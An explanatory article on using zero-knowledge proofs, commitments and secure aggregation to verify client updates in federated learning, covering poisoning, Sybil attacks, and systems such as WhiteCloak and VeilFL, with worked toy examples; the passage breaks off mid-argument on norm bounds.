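# Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Client Updates in Federated Learning

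## Federated learning, hidden updates and the tools for proving things about them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server sends the current model to a set of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. The server combines the updates and repeats the process. Because an update can reveal the data behind it, many systems hide individual updates from the server and show it only their total. This protects honest clients, but it also prevents the server from inspecting what a dishonest client sends. With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can convince the server that a hidden update has some property, such as small size, while revealing nothing else about it.

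*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the standard algorithm. It focused on data held on phones, such as photographs and typed messages. Groups of hospitals and firms have since become a second setting. A large survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), gives rough sizes for both. A phone deployment draws on a million to ten billion devices and picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those in a round drop out midway. A federation of organisations has 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round. Generating a proof may be feasible overnight on a hospital's machines but impractical on a phone.

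### One round of federated averaging

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers, its parameters. At round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the vector of slopes of the model's error with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step downhill. After one or more passes over its data it has its own version $w^k$, and its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. The server then computes

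$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n$ counts the examples of all the clients in the round. A client with 300 examples weighs three times as much as a client with 100.

If each client takes a single step on all its data, the update is the gradient multiplied by a step size. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FedSGD. They preferred several local steps because these cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They assumed that a phone uploads at 1 MB per second or less, and that its computation is negligible by comparison. Cryptographic proofs make the second assumption somewhat less realistic because they add to the phone's computation.

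The example used from here on has three clients, A, B and C, with equal amounts of data, and a model with two parameters. A's honest update is (2, 1) and B's is (1, 2), so the honest average is (1.5, 1.5). C is malicious and sends (60, −60). The three updates add up to (63, −57), so their average is (21, −19), which does not reflect what A and B learned. C can choose this average in advance by multiplying the target by three and subtracting the sum of the other two updates. For a target of (21, −19), C sends (63, −57) − (3, 3) = (60, −60). C has to guess the sum (3, 3), but an error in the guess moves the average by only a third of that error.

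### What an update gives away

An update is computed from the training examples, and an observer can sometimes use it to recover information about them. McMahan and colleagues give a simple case in a footnote. If a model's input records which words occur in a text, the gradient is non-zero only in the entries for words the user typed, so those entries reveal the words.

Neural networks can leak training data in a less obvious way. In a fully connected first layer with ReLU activation, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If only one training example $x$ activates a neuron, then by the chain rule the gradient for that neuron's weights is $c \cdot x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, for some number $c$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly. For example, if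 $x$ = (3, 5) and $c$ = 0.2, the server sees (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and dividing them gives (3, 5).

In a larger batch, most neurons respond to several examples, and the division returns a useless mixture. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem by peeling. The attack recovers the examples that are the only ones some neuron responds to, then subtracts their contribution from the gradient. That leaves other neurons with a single example, and the process repeats. A server that only observes an honestly trained network recovers 94–100% of batches of up to 128 ImageNet photographs, each with its label. However, the attack needs a single FedSGD round and a network that begins with the right kind of layer.

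An older kind of attack requires less of the network. The attacker guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered images to the pixel and text to the word fragment from shared gradients. Researchers dispute how well this works on realistic systems. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried gradient matching on current image classifiers and object detectors. They judge reconstruction improbable in modern configurations, even from a batch of one image, as long as the server does not tamper with the model. They exclude attackers who have a learned model of what the data look like, as well as closed-form attacks like the division above. They exclude closed-form attacks partly because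 those typically need a tampering server, though the peeling attack does not.

So leakage depends heavily on the architecture and the training settings, and a client usually controls neither. Even the possibility of leakage can hold back a project. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might expose patients' information, and the project was not extended.

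### Masks that cancel in the sum

Federated averaging needs only the total of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server this total without revealing any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard construction. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, called a mask. The client that comes first in a fixed order adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. All arithmetic is modulo some number, so results wrap round like hours on a clock and a masked value can fall anywhere in the range.

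Let the modulus be 1009, and let the masks be (417, 88) for the pair A and B, (250, 730) for A and C, and (903, 301) for B and C.

| Client | Update | Masks | Vector sent, modulo 1009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | + (417, 88) + (250, 730) | (669, 819) |
| B | (1, 2) | − (417, 88) + (903, 301) | (487, 215) |
| C | (60, −60) | − (250, 730) − (903, 301) | (925, 927) |
| Sum | (63, −57) | (0, 0) | (63, 952) |

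Numbers above half the modulus stand for negative ones, so 952 means −57. The server divides (63, −57) by three and gets (21, −19). If C had sent an honest (2, 2) under the same masks, the server would have received (867, 989) instead of (925, 927), and neither pair looks more suspicious than the other. Bonawitz and colleagues state in a lemma that, once the total is fixed, the masked vectors are uniformly random among all vectors that sum to that total.

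Exchanging masks as long as the model would use too much bandwidth, so each pair of clients uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on a short secret seed and expands it into a mask with a pseudorandom generator. Dropouts are a harder problem. If B disappears after the clients have fixed their masks, B's masks remain in the total and make it wrong. Each client therefore splits the key behind its masks into shares and distributes them among the others. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, so the remaining clients can help the server remove a missing client's masks.

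But a server could declare B missing, collect the shares of B's key, and then unmask B's message when it arrives late. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that mask's seed too. For any given client, an honest survivor releases a share of either the key or the second seed, never both.

The overhead for clients is modest. With about 16,000 clients and 16 million parameters, each client sends 1.98 times as much data as it would in the clear. With 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, each client's computation takes 0.85 seconds. The server's takes 2 seconds if no clients drop out and 143 seconds if 30% do.

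Sharing masks between every pair of clients becomes a burden as the group grows. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) lets each client share masks with only a logarithmic number of others. If the server follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, this version can handle a billion clients with the same per-client overhead as the older protocol with a thousand. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the change reduces the server's communication and verification overhead for $N$ clients from order $N^2$ to order $N \log N$.

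### Why hiding helps a poisoner

C's attack is an instance of model poisoning, in which the attacker crafts an update directly instead of producing it by honest training. In data poisoning, the attacker follows the training procedure but uses corrupted or mislabelled examples. Because bad data lead to a bad update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, and they conjecture that model poisoning is strictly more powerful. A proof that an update came from the prescribed training rules out C's (60, −60), but it doesn't rule out a data poisoner's update, because the data poisoner did run that training and can prove it.

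Attacks also differ in aim. Some ruin the model's accuracy, which the server will eventually detect. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chose. In the standard example, a classifier labels green cars as birds but does well on everything else, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor.

A single compromised client can plant a backdoor in one round. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) did this in a digit recogniser with 30 clients and an image classifier with 40. The attacker trained on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples, then multiplied the update by 30 for the digit recogniser and by 100 for the image classifier so that it survived the averaging. Limiting the size of updates stops this attack, but not every backdoor.

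If the server could see the updates in the example, it could easily defend itself by taking medians instead of averages. The median of the first coordinates 2, 1 and 60 is 2, and the median of the second coordinates 1, 2 and −60 is 1. The result is (2, 1), so C's update has almost no effect. Rules like this are called robust aggregation. They have their own weaknesses, and nearly all of them compare updates with one another, which the server can't do with masked vectors because it learns only their sum. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that under this encryption the attacker can submit any parameters, and the server may have no validation data to detect them.

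Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They expected to recognise an obviously malformed total and repeat the round with other clients, but conceded that a client that merely doubled its true values would be hard to catch. They mentioned zero-knowledge proofs that inputs lie in the correct range as a possible remedy, but set it aside because even one such proof, using the best technique they knew of, would require more resources than the whole protocol. Two years later, Avent and colleagues identified zero-knowledge proofs as a route to what they call verifiability. Clients could prove that their inputs obey the protocol, and the server could prove that it had combined them faithfully. They still considered efficient use in federated learning an open problem.

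Testing the finished model is not enough. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. They conclude that the evidence has to concern the training process.

### Fixing a hidden number: encoding and commitments

Proof systems mostly compute with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, while model parameters are fractions, so the client converts them using fixed-point encoding. It multiplies each parameter by a fixed scale, say 256, and rounds, so that 0.37 becomes 95. It writes a negative number $-x$ as $p - x$, just as 952 stood for −57 above, where $p$ was the prime 1009. Addition then gives the correct result as long as the true total stays below $p/2$ in absolute value.

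Multiplication is riskier. The squared length of C's update is 60² + 60² = 7200, but modulo 1009 this wraps around to 137, the squared length of a fairly short vector. Practical systems use far larger primes, which makes accidental wraparound easy to avoid, but a cheating client can deliberately look for values that wrap around to a small number. Any proof about size has to rule these out.

The client must also pin down which update it is making claims about. Otherwise C could prove something true about (2, 1) and feed (60, −60) into the sum. A commitment does this: it fixes a secret value without revealing it. Most of the systems in this field use the kind that Torben Pedersen proposed in 1991. Take a group, a set of elements that one can multiply, in which nobody can feasibly recover an exponent from a power. Take two elements $g$ and $h$ such that nobody knows which power of $g$ equals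 $h$. The commitment to $x$ is

$$C = g^x h^r$$

where $r$ is a fresh random number. To open the commitment, the client reveals $x$ and $r$.

A small example shows how the commitment $g^x h^r$ behaves. Let $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, with multiplication modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11. Client A commits to its first coordinate, 2, with $r = 5$, and gets 2² · 3⁵ = 972, which is 6 modulo 23. Client B commits to its first coordinate, 1, with $r = 3$, and gets 2 · 3³ = 54, which is 8 modulo 23. The product of the two commitments is 48, or 2 modulo 23. A commitment to the sum of the coordinates, 3, with the sum of the randomness, 8, is 2³ · 3⁸, which is also 2 modulo 23. Multiplying commitments adds their contents because multiplying powers adds exponents, so $g^x h^r \cdot g^{x'} h^{r'} = g^{x+x'} h^{r+r'}$.

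The commitment 6 hides A's value completely, since for every possible $x$ some $r$ gives 6. It binds A only if A cannot find the exponent linking $g$ and $h$. In this toy group, anyone can find that 3 is 2⁸ modulo 23, and A could then also open 6 as the value 1 with $r = 1$, since 2 · 3 = 6. Real systems use groups with something like 2²⁵⁰ elements, where no known method on an ordinary computer can feasibly find the exponent.

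The additive property lets commitments work with secure aggregation. The server multiplies all the clients' commitments to get a commitment to the total. It already knows the total from the masked sum, and if the clients send their random numbers $r$ through the same masking, it also learns the sum of those and can check both sums against the combined commitment. The check fails if a client put something into the sum other than what it committed to. Lycklama and colleagues chose these commitments for RoFL because they fit the masking protocols already in use.

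### Proving without revealing

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about a secret is true. Avent and colleagues list three defining properties. Completeness means that an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a false statement never convinces the verifier or, in practice, does so with only negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the secret except that the statement is true.

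A short protocol in the style of Claus Schnorr shows how all of them can hold at the same time. The client wants to prove that it knows the $x$ and $r$ inside its commitment $C$.

1. The client picks random numbers $s$ and $t$ and sends $a = g^s h^t$.
2. The server replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. The client answers with $z = s + ex$ and $y = t + er$.
4. The server checks that $g^z h^y = a \cdot C^e$.

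An honest client passes because the exponents on the two sides are the same. A client that does not know $x$ could prepare an answer for one guessed challenge, but to answer two different challenges $e$ and $e'$ with the same $a$, it would need two answers $z$ and $z'$, from which it could compute $x = (z - z')/(e - e')$. The server learns nothing from the exchange, because it could have written a convincing transcript alone by choosing $e$, $z$ and $y$ first and then computing the $a$ that fits.

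The back-and-forth is awkward for a phone that may go offline between messages. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found the usual remedy in 1986, which reduces the proof to a single message by having the client compute the challenge itself as a hash of $C$, $a$ and the statement. The client cannot tailor $a$ to get a convenient challenge, because any change to $a$ changes the hash unpredictably. The security argument depends on the assumption that the hash function behaves like a truly random one. The hash should also include the round number and the client's identity, because otherwise a client could replay an old proof or copy somebody else's. Rizzini and colleagues include this binding to the round in their definition of evidence.

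C passes this test as easily as A does, of course. It knows perfectly well that it committed to 60.

### Range proofs and general-purpose SNARKs

A range proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies in a given interval. Suppose every coordinate must lie between −8 and 7. The client adds 8 and proves that the result lies between 0 and 15, which means it can be written with four binary digits. A's coordinate 2 becomes 10, or 1010 in binary. The client commits to each digit $b$ and proves that it is 0 or 1 by proving that $b(b-1) = 0$. The server uses the additive property to check that the digits recombine into the committed number. C's 60 becomes 68, and its −60 becomes −52, or 957 modulo 1009. Neither fits into four binary digits. But the commitments and proofs for every digit of every parameter would be enormous in total.

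Bulletproofs, a system from 2018, shorten the proof by combining all the digit checks into one equation between two long vectors and then repeatedly folding the vectors to half their length. The size of the proof therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. For one 64-bit number, the proof takes 672 bytes if a group element takes 32. For a million 8-bit numbers, it is still under 2 kilobytes. Bulletproofs do not shrink the commitments, though. A million of them at 32 bytes each come to more than 30 megabytes, which would take half a minute to upload at the speed that McMahan and colleagues assumed.

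SNARKs can prove statements about arbitrary computations. The prover writes the computation as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications modulo $p$, and produces a short proof that it knows secret inputs that satisfy the circuit. The best-known design is Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016. Its proofs contain three group elements and take up less than 200 bytes, regardless of the circuit's size.

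Groth16 needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters for each circuit from secret random numbers and then destroys those numbers. Anyone who keeps them can forge proofs of false statements, so who should run the setup depends on who is proving. A server that checks clients' proofs could run it alone, since it would only fool itself by forging them, although clients should still check that the parameters are well formed and will not leak the clients' secrets. If the server is the one proving something, a setup it ran alone would be worthless because it could forge its own proofs. Newer transparent systems need no secret numbers for setup but, according to Rizzini and colleagues, produce larger proofs.

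| | Trusted setup | Proof size | Prover's work | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs range proof | None | Logarithmic in the number of digits | Proportional to the number of digits | Proportional to the number of digits |
| Groth16 | For each circuit | Constant | Slightly more than proportional to the circuit | Small, plus a part proportional to the public inputs |
| Transparent hash-based proofs | None | Larger, often tens of kilobytes or more | Slightly more than proportional to the computation | Grows slowly with the computation |

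A SNARK's short proofs and fast checks mostly benefit the verifier. The prover, which here is the client, has to process every step of the circuit with cryptographic operations far slower than the arithmetic they certify. A rule like "every coordinate lies between −8 and 7" does not require a general circuit, and Bulletproofs can prove it directly on the Pedersen commitments that tie the update to the sum. A rule about the model's error on some data, or about the training itself, needs a very large number of multiplications and comparisons, so a phone or a hospital has to do the slow work of generating a general-purpose proof.

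## What a client can claim about its update

Before choosing a proof system, a designer has to decide what the client should prove. Designers break honesty down into narrower statements because no circuit can express "this update is honest". Rizzini and colleagues sort the statements in existing systems into four types of claim: data binding, training correctness, admissibility and uniqueness.

### The four claims

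Each claim refers to a public record. For client $i$ in round $t$, the record is

$$x = (\mathrm{ctx}_t,\ i,\ d_i,\ c_i,\ m_i)$$

Here $d_i$ represents the client's data set without revealing it, usually as a commitment, and $c_i$ does the same for the update. The last entry, $m_i$, holds extra details such as the number of training examples. The context $\mathrm{ctx}_t$ contains the proof system's public parameters, the declared rules for training and admission, the current model and an identifier for the round. The client uses its secrets to produce evidence about $x$, and a verifier needs only $x$ and that evidence.

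| Claim | Statement | Main public inputs | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The data match the commitment that the client published earlier under the declared data policy | Data commitment, data policy | The data |
| Training correctness | The declared training, run from the current model on the committed data, produced the update | Training rules, current model, data commitment, update commitment | The data and the update |
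| Admissibility | The update meets the conditions for admission | Admission rule, update commitment | The update |
| Uniqueness | The client made this evidence for this round and this model | Round identifier, current model | None of its own |

A training proof establishes training correctness. Norm-bound proofs and policy proofs both establish admissibility. A norm-bound proof shows that an update stays within a size limit, and a policy proof shows that it meets some other agreed condition, such as a maximum error on committed data.

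### Which claims imply which

Data binding commits a client to a data set but doesn't constrain its update. In VPFL, for example, one of the systems in the survey, clients commit to their data before training starts, and the people who supplied the data can check that the commitment includes their records. But the clients never prove that they used those records to compute their updates.

Training correctness ties the update to the data and the current model, but on its own it lets the client use any data, so a client can cheat by inventing some. Suppose the model in the running example predicts a number by multiplying each of two inputs by its own parameter and adding the results. Training minimises the squared error, and both parameters are currently 0. C invents a single training example with inputs (1, −1) and the target value 300. The model predicts 0, so the gradient is 2 · (0 − 300)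 · (1, −1) = (−600, 600), and one downhill step of size 0.1 gives the update (60, −60). C has followed the training procedure exactly and can prove it, so a training proof rules out this update only if other rules stop C from choosing data to produce it.

Data binding removes some of this freedom, because C has to commit to its data before training starts. C can't invent a new example every round, but it can keep using the old one. If the server adds the average (21, −19) to the model, the same example produces (52, −52) in the next round. A limit on the size of updates would stop both, and so would a data policy that restricts the target values, if C has to prove it complied.

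Training correctness implies admissibility only if the declared procedure enforces the admission rule. For example, if training ends by scaling any update longer than 3 down to length 3, a proof of training also proves that the update is no longer than 3. Without such a step, a correctly trained update may violate the rule. Admissibility does not imply training correctness, because, as Rizzini and colleagues point out, anyone can pick a vector that satisfies the rule without training.

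Uniqueness is a property of the evidence and can accompany any of the other claims.

### Testing the claims on hard cases

Suppose that the admission rule limits the length of an update to 3, and that every client has committed to a data set.

**A short vector without training.** C does no training and picks (−2, −1) at random. Its length is about 2.24, the same as A's honest (2, 1). The average of the three updates falls from the honest (1.5, 1.5) to about (0.33, 0.67). C can prove data binding, because it has committed to data that it never used, and it can prove that its vector is short. Only a training proof excludes this update. Such cheating is called free-riding when the client wants the finished model, or a payment, without doing the work. Rizzini and colleagues suggest that even a proof of the local model's accuracy arguably prevents free-riding. That depends on the accuracy threshold,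 because a client that returns the current model unchanged passes any test that the current model already passes.

A hospital could mark its ill patients as healthy, commit to those records and train exactly as the rules require. All four claims would still hold, as long as the update isn't unusually large. The commitment prevents the hospital from changing its data later, but the data may have been false from the start. The data policy could require a laboratory to sign every label, but then the laboratory would have to be trusted instead of the hospital.

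**An old update sent again.** The challenge hash includes the round number, so the server can reject a proof reused from an earlier round. In the toy group from the commitment example, A committed to the value 2 with randomness 5, and the commitment was 6. In round 7, A picks $s = 4$ and $t = 7$ and computes $a$ = 2⁴ · 3⁷, which is 9 modulo 23. Suppose the hash gives the challenge 3. A answers with $z$ = 4 + 3 · 2 = 10 and $y$ = 7 + 3 · 5 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. The check succeeds because 2¹⁰ · 3⁰ and 9 · 6³ both equal 12 modulo 23. If somebody submits the same proof in round 8, the new round number changes the challenge, say to 8. The right-hand side is then 9 · 6⁸, which is 1 modulo 23 instead of 12, so the server rejects the proof.

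Although this stops the reuse of old evidence, a client can still reuse its own old vector. It still knows the secret, so it can commit to the same numbers again and generate a new norm-bound proof for round 8. Only a training proof can detect this, because the model has changed since round 7 and the same training would now give a different result.

One attacker can pose as fifty clients, each of which commits to data, trains on it, stays within the limit and binds its evidence to the round. A claim about a single update can't show that one person controls all fifty.

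| Case | Data binding | Training correctness | Admissibility | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short vector, no training | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Training on flipped labels | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Old update with its old proof | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Old update with a new proof | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fifty identities that train by the rules | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

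### Who can check the evidence

Evidence that convinces the server may be useless to everyone else. Rizzini and colleagues therefore ask who can check each system's evidence (the server, the other clients, an outside auditor or the general public) and whether they check it during the round or afterwards.

The server needs to check each client's proof before it adds the update to the total. A poisoned model also harms the other clients, but they have to trust the server's check unless they receive the public record and the proofs. Publishing these doesn't expose the updates, but it uses bandwidth and computation if each of 500 phones has to check the proofs of the other 499.

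An auditor usually arrives later and needs a record that nobody could have altered since. The auditor also has to trust the proof system's setup, so a Groth16 setup that the server ran alone is enough for the server but not for the auditor. Rizzini and colleagues leave out several well-known schemes partly because those schemes rely on secret parameters that a trusted authority gives only to the participants, so an outsider can't verify anything.

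Some systems use trusted hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a report about the code it is running. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer's keys, and somebody has to read the code to check that it trains correctly, because the signature only identifies the program.

### How many systems address each claim

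The survey covers 13 systems, seven based on cryptographic proofs and six on trusted hardware. For each claim, Rizzini and colleagues count the systems that address it, estimate how the work grows, and score ease of implementation out of 5, where 5 is easiest. They call these scores subjective.

| Claim | Systems, out of 13 | Work grows with | Ease, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | 2 | Size of the data set | 4 |
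| Training correctness | 6 | Passes over the data × size of the data set × size of the model | 1 |
| Admissibility | 5 | Size of the model | 3 |
| Uniqueness | 1 | Nothing (constant) | 5 |

So the claim they rate hardest is the one most systems attempt, while few systems address the two easiest. Measurements from VerifiableFL, one of the 13 systems, support their ordering. In tests that trained the language model GPT-2 with four clients, the overhead per client and round was about 866 seconds for training correctness and 117 seconds for admissibility, but only 0.62 seconds for data binding and 0.69 seconds for uniqueness. VerifiableFL relies on a proposed kind of trusted hardware, so zero-knowledge proofs would give very different absolute figures.

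The counts are rough. Elsewhere, the survey lists three systems with verifiable use of data, not two. The count of one for uniqueness also looks low. In Sentinel, another of the 13, the server sends each client a fresh challenge every round, and the client's hardware includes that challenge in the signed report, which is what uniqueness requires. The sample also omits RoFL, so the five systems under admissibility do not represent all the work on norm bounds.

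### Why the clients have to be countable

The public record contains the client's index $i$, which the four claims assume is correct. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, list client identity as a separate trust issue, alongside local data, local training, model evaluation and model aggregation. They cite one work that uses zero-knowledge proofs for identity, compared with four for local training.

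In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many identities to gain influence. Suppose a round has $n$ clients with equal weight, and each update has length at most $B$. An attacker with $k$ identities can then shift the average by up to $kB/n$. With 1,000 clients and $B = 3$, one identity can shift the average by up to 0.003, and fifty can shift it by up to 0.15.

Robust aggregation has the same weakness. Taking medians made C harmless in the three-client example, but if C joins three times, the first coordinates are 1, 2, 60, 60 and 60, and the median is 60.

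An attacker can sometimes gain extra weight without extra identities. Federated averaging weights each client by the number of training examples it reports in $m_i$. A client that reports fifty times its true number gets the weight of fifty clients its size, unless it has to prove that the number matches its committed data.

According to Rizzini and colleagues, none of the 13 systems fully resolves Sybil attacks. They say practical defences still have to come from outside the proofs, for example through deposits or quotas, certified identities, or agreements between participating organisations.

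Identity also matters after a client has cheated. If the server knows the clients by name, it can ban C. But some clients may not want the server to know that they took part, since membership of a study on a particular disease, for instance, may be sensitive in itself. Anonymous credentials let a client prove that it is registered without revealing which registered client it is. However, if C gets a new credential every round, banning the old one does not keep C out.

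### WhiteCloak: banning a client without learning its name

*WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, NDSS security conference, 2026) keeps a client banned even if it changes its credential. It builds on ACORN, a 2023 protocol that extends secure aggregation with proofs about the inputs. The additions use a pseudorandom function $F$, which turns a key and a number into an output that looks random to anyone without the key.

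1. An issuer checks the client's real identity and signs a commitment to its unique ID, $i$.
2. In every round, the client draws a random number $\xi$ and computes the credential $F_i(\xi)$, with its ID as the key. It sends the credential and $\xi$ to the server.
3. The client proves that the issuer signed its ID, that it derived the credential from that ID, and that its ID did not produce any credential on the blacklist.
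4. The server checks the proofs and runs ACORN as usual with the clients that pass.
5. If a client's input fails ACORN's checks, the server records the client's credential and random number and removes its input from the total.

The blacklist works because it stores the random number next to each credential. Suppose C appeared in round 7 with the number $\xi_7$ and was caught. In round 8 it has a new credential, but it must still prove that its ID and $\xi_7$ do not produce the blacklisted entry. C can't complete this proof because its ID and $\xi_7$ do produce that entry, but A can because its ID gives a different result.

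All the proofs must use the same ID. Otherwise, C could use its own ID in the registration proof and a friend's in the blacklist proof. These are Groth16 proofs, and in their ordinary form the server would see the shared ID. WhiteCloak wraps them in another proof, which shows that they have a common input without revealing it.

The blacklist has $q$ levels. A client moves up one level with each offence and is banned only at the top level. Excluding a cheater's input leaves unmatched masks in the total, which the server removes as it would after a client drops out.

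A client can also ruin the total by using a wrong mask. ACORN can detect this but can't identify which client did it. In WhiteCloak, both clients in a pair commit to the mask they share. If the commitments disagree, both have to reveal the mask, and the other clients reconstruct the correct one from their shares to find out which client lied.

Lu and colleagues tested WhiteCloak on a desktop computer with 500 clients and 25 blacklisted credentials. For a digit recogniser with 19,000 parameters, a round took 8.07 seconds, compared with 6.65 seconds for ACORN alone. The blacklist proofs accounted for 0.76 seconds of the difference and removing inputs for 0.66. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, WhiteCloak added 1.77 seconds to a round of about 520 seconds. The extra communication was about 36 KB per client in both cases, though the paper's text also gives 0.03 KB, apparently a slip for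 megabytes. The overhead of the blacklist proofs doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it grows with the number of newly banned credentials, since clients can reuse their proofs for older entries.

WhiteCloak assumes that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could blacklist innocent clients, and Lu and colleagues only sketch a shared public record that would expose this. Anonymity also depends on the issuer, which records the IDs that clients present to it. Anyone who knows a client's ID can combine it with the public $\xi$ to recompute the credential, so an issuer that kept the list could match IDs to credentials and identify the participants.

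The three statements a client proves also do not limit it to one credential per round. C could draw fifty random numbers and enter the same round under fifty credentials, all derived from one valid ID.

### VeilFL: linking faults first and naming the client later

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) limits each registered client to one accepted update per round. Its anonymity proof holds even if the adversary has everything the issuer retained from registration. Each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it and sends one to each of two servers, which must not collude. The servers then use PINE, a 2024 protocol, to check together that the hidden update respects a norm bound.

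1. **Enrolment.** The client picks a secret number $u$, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. The issuer also stores the value $K^u$ next to the client's name, where $K$ is the public key of an identification committee.
2. **Pseudonym.** In each round, everyone hashes the round's context to get the same group element $\hat{g}$. The client computes its pseudonym for the round, $\hat{g}^u$.
3. **Sealed trace.** The client encrypts $g^u$ so that only a separate tracing committee can open it.
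4. **Proof.** A single proof shows that the signed credential, the pseudonym and the sealed trace all contain the same $u$. It also covers hashes of the two private messages, so nobody can combine halves of different submissions.
5. **Checks.** The servers compare pseudonyms. If two different submissions share one, the servers discard both and record a fault. They ignore an exact repeat, which may be a network error. The remaining updates go through the size check, and a failed check is also a fault.
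6. **Linking.** For each recorded fault, the tracing committee opens the sealed trace and publishes $g^u$. This value is the same for all faults by one client, so anyone can count them.
7. **Identification.** Once $q$ faults share the same $g^u$, the identification committee converts it into $K^u$, and the issuer looks up the name.

In the toy group, let $g = 2$ and let C's secret be $u = 4$. If the hash gives 3 in round 7 and 6 in round 8, C's pseudonyms are 3⁴ = 12 and 6⁴ = 8 modulo 23. A second submission in round 7 would have the same pseudonym, 12. In a group of realistic size, nobody could tell that the pseudonyms from the two rounds belong to the same client. When the tracing committee opens a fault from either round, it gets 2⁴ = 16. If the identification committee's secret is 3, its public key is 2³ = 8, and the issuer stored 8⁴ = 2 at enrolment. The committee finds C's entry by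 computing 16³, which is also 2.

Submissions that pass every check stay sealed, even after the client is named for other faults. Mishra and colleagues separate linking from naming because one oversized update may be an accident, but several from the same client probably aren't.

The two kinds of fault also differ in who can check them. Anyone can confirm a duplicate by checking the published parts for two valid submissions with the same pseudonym. A failed size check depends on the private messages to the two servers, so an outsider can't repeat it and has to rely on both servers' signatures. The threat model excludes collusion between the servers, which could let them accuse an honest client and reconstruct its update.

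Preparing a VeilFL submission took a median of 2.11 milliseconds and checking one took 3.01 on a single thread of an Intel Core Ultra 7 processor. Checking 1,000 together reduced the time to 1.86 milliseconds each. VeilFL adds 1,248 bytes per client across the two connections, and linking or naming takes less than 4.3 milliseconds even when five of nine committee members have to cooperate. These figures leave out PINE itself, training and network delays. The times are far below WhiteCloak's 0.76 seconds for blacklist proofs, though the two teams used different machines. A VeilFL client proves a few equations between group elements directly, without a SNARK or a blacklist.

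VeilFL reveals the name of a client that fails a check, and the organisation running the project decides how to respond, for example by refusing to renew the client's credential. VeilFL and WhiteCloak both react only to failed checks, so the hospital with flipped labels would never appear in VeilFL's log or on WhiteCloak's blacklist.

Both also need an issuer that registers each real participant only once. Mishra and colleagues exclude fraudulent registrations and shared credentials from their threat model, and Lu and colleagues assume that the issuer verifies every identity. For a dozen hospitals, a signed contract may be enough. For phones, the issuer has to tie each registration to something scarce, such as a key built into the device, but an attacker who buys fifty phones would still get fifty valid credentials.

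## What a limit on update size protects against

A properly registered client can still send a harmful update. The simplest admission rule against this is a norm bound, a limit $B$ on the update's size. The L2 norm of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Client A's honest update, (2, 1), has an L2 norm of 2.24, and client C's update, (60, −60), has an L2 norm of 84.9. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, which is 2 for A and 60 for C.

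A server that can read the updates enforces an L2 bound $B$ by clipping, which scales any longer update down to length $B$ without changing its direction. When updates are hidden, each client must clip its own update and prove that it respects the bound, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) treats clipping and rejection as equivalent against an attacker who knows the bound, because that attacker would never send a longer update. Experiments with server-side clipping therefore also show what proofs of update size can achieve.

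### The argument for a bound

The case for norm bounds has three premises.

1. An attacker who wants to change the model a lot in one round needs a large update, because averaging divides it by the number of clients $n$.
2. A bound $B$ limits one client's pull on the average to $B/n$.
3. An attacker controls few of the clients that the server selects, so it can't make up for weak pulls by making many of them.

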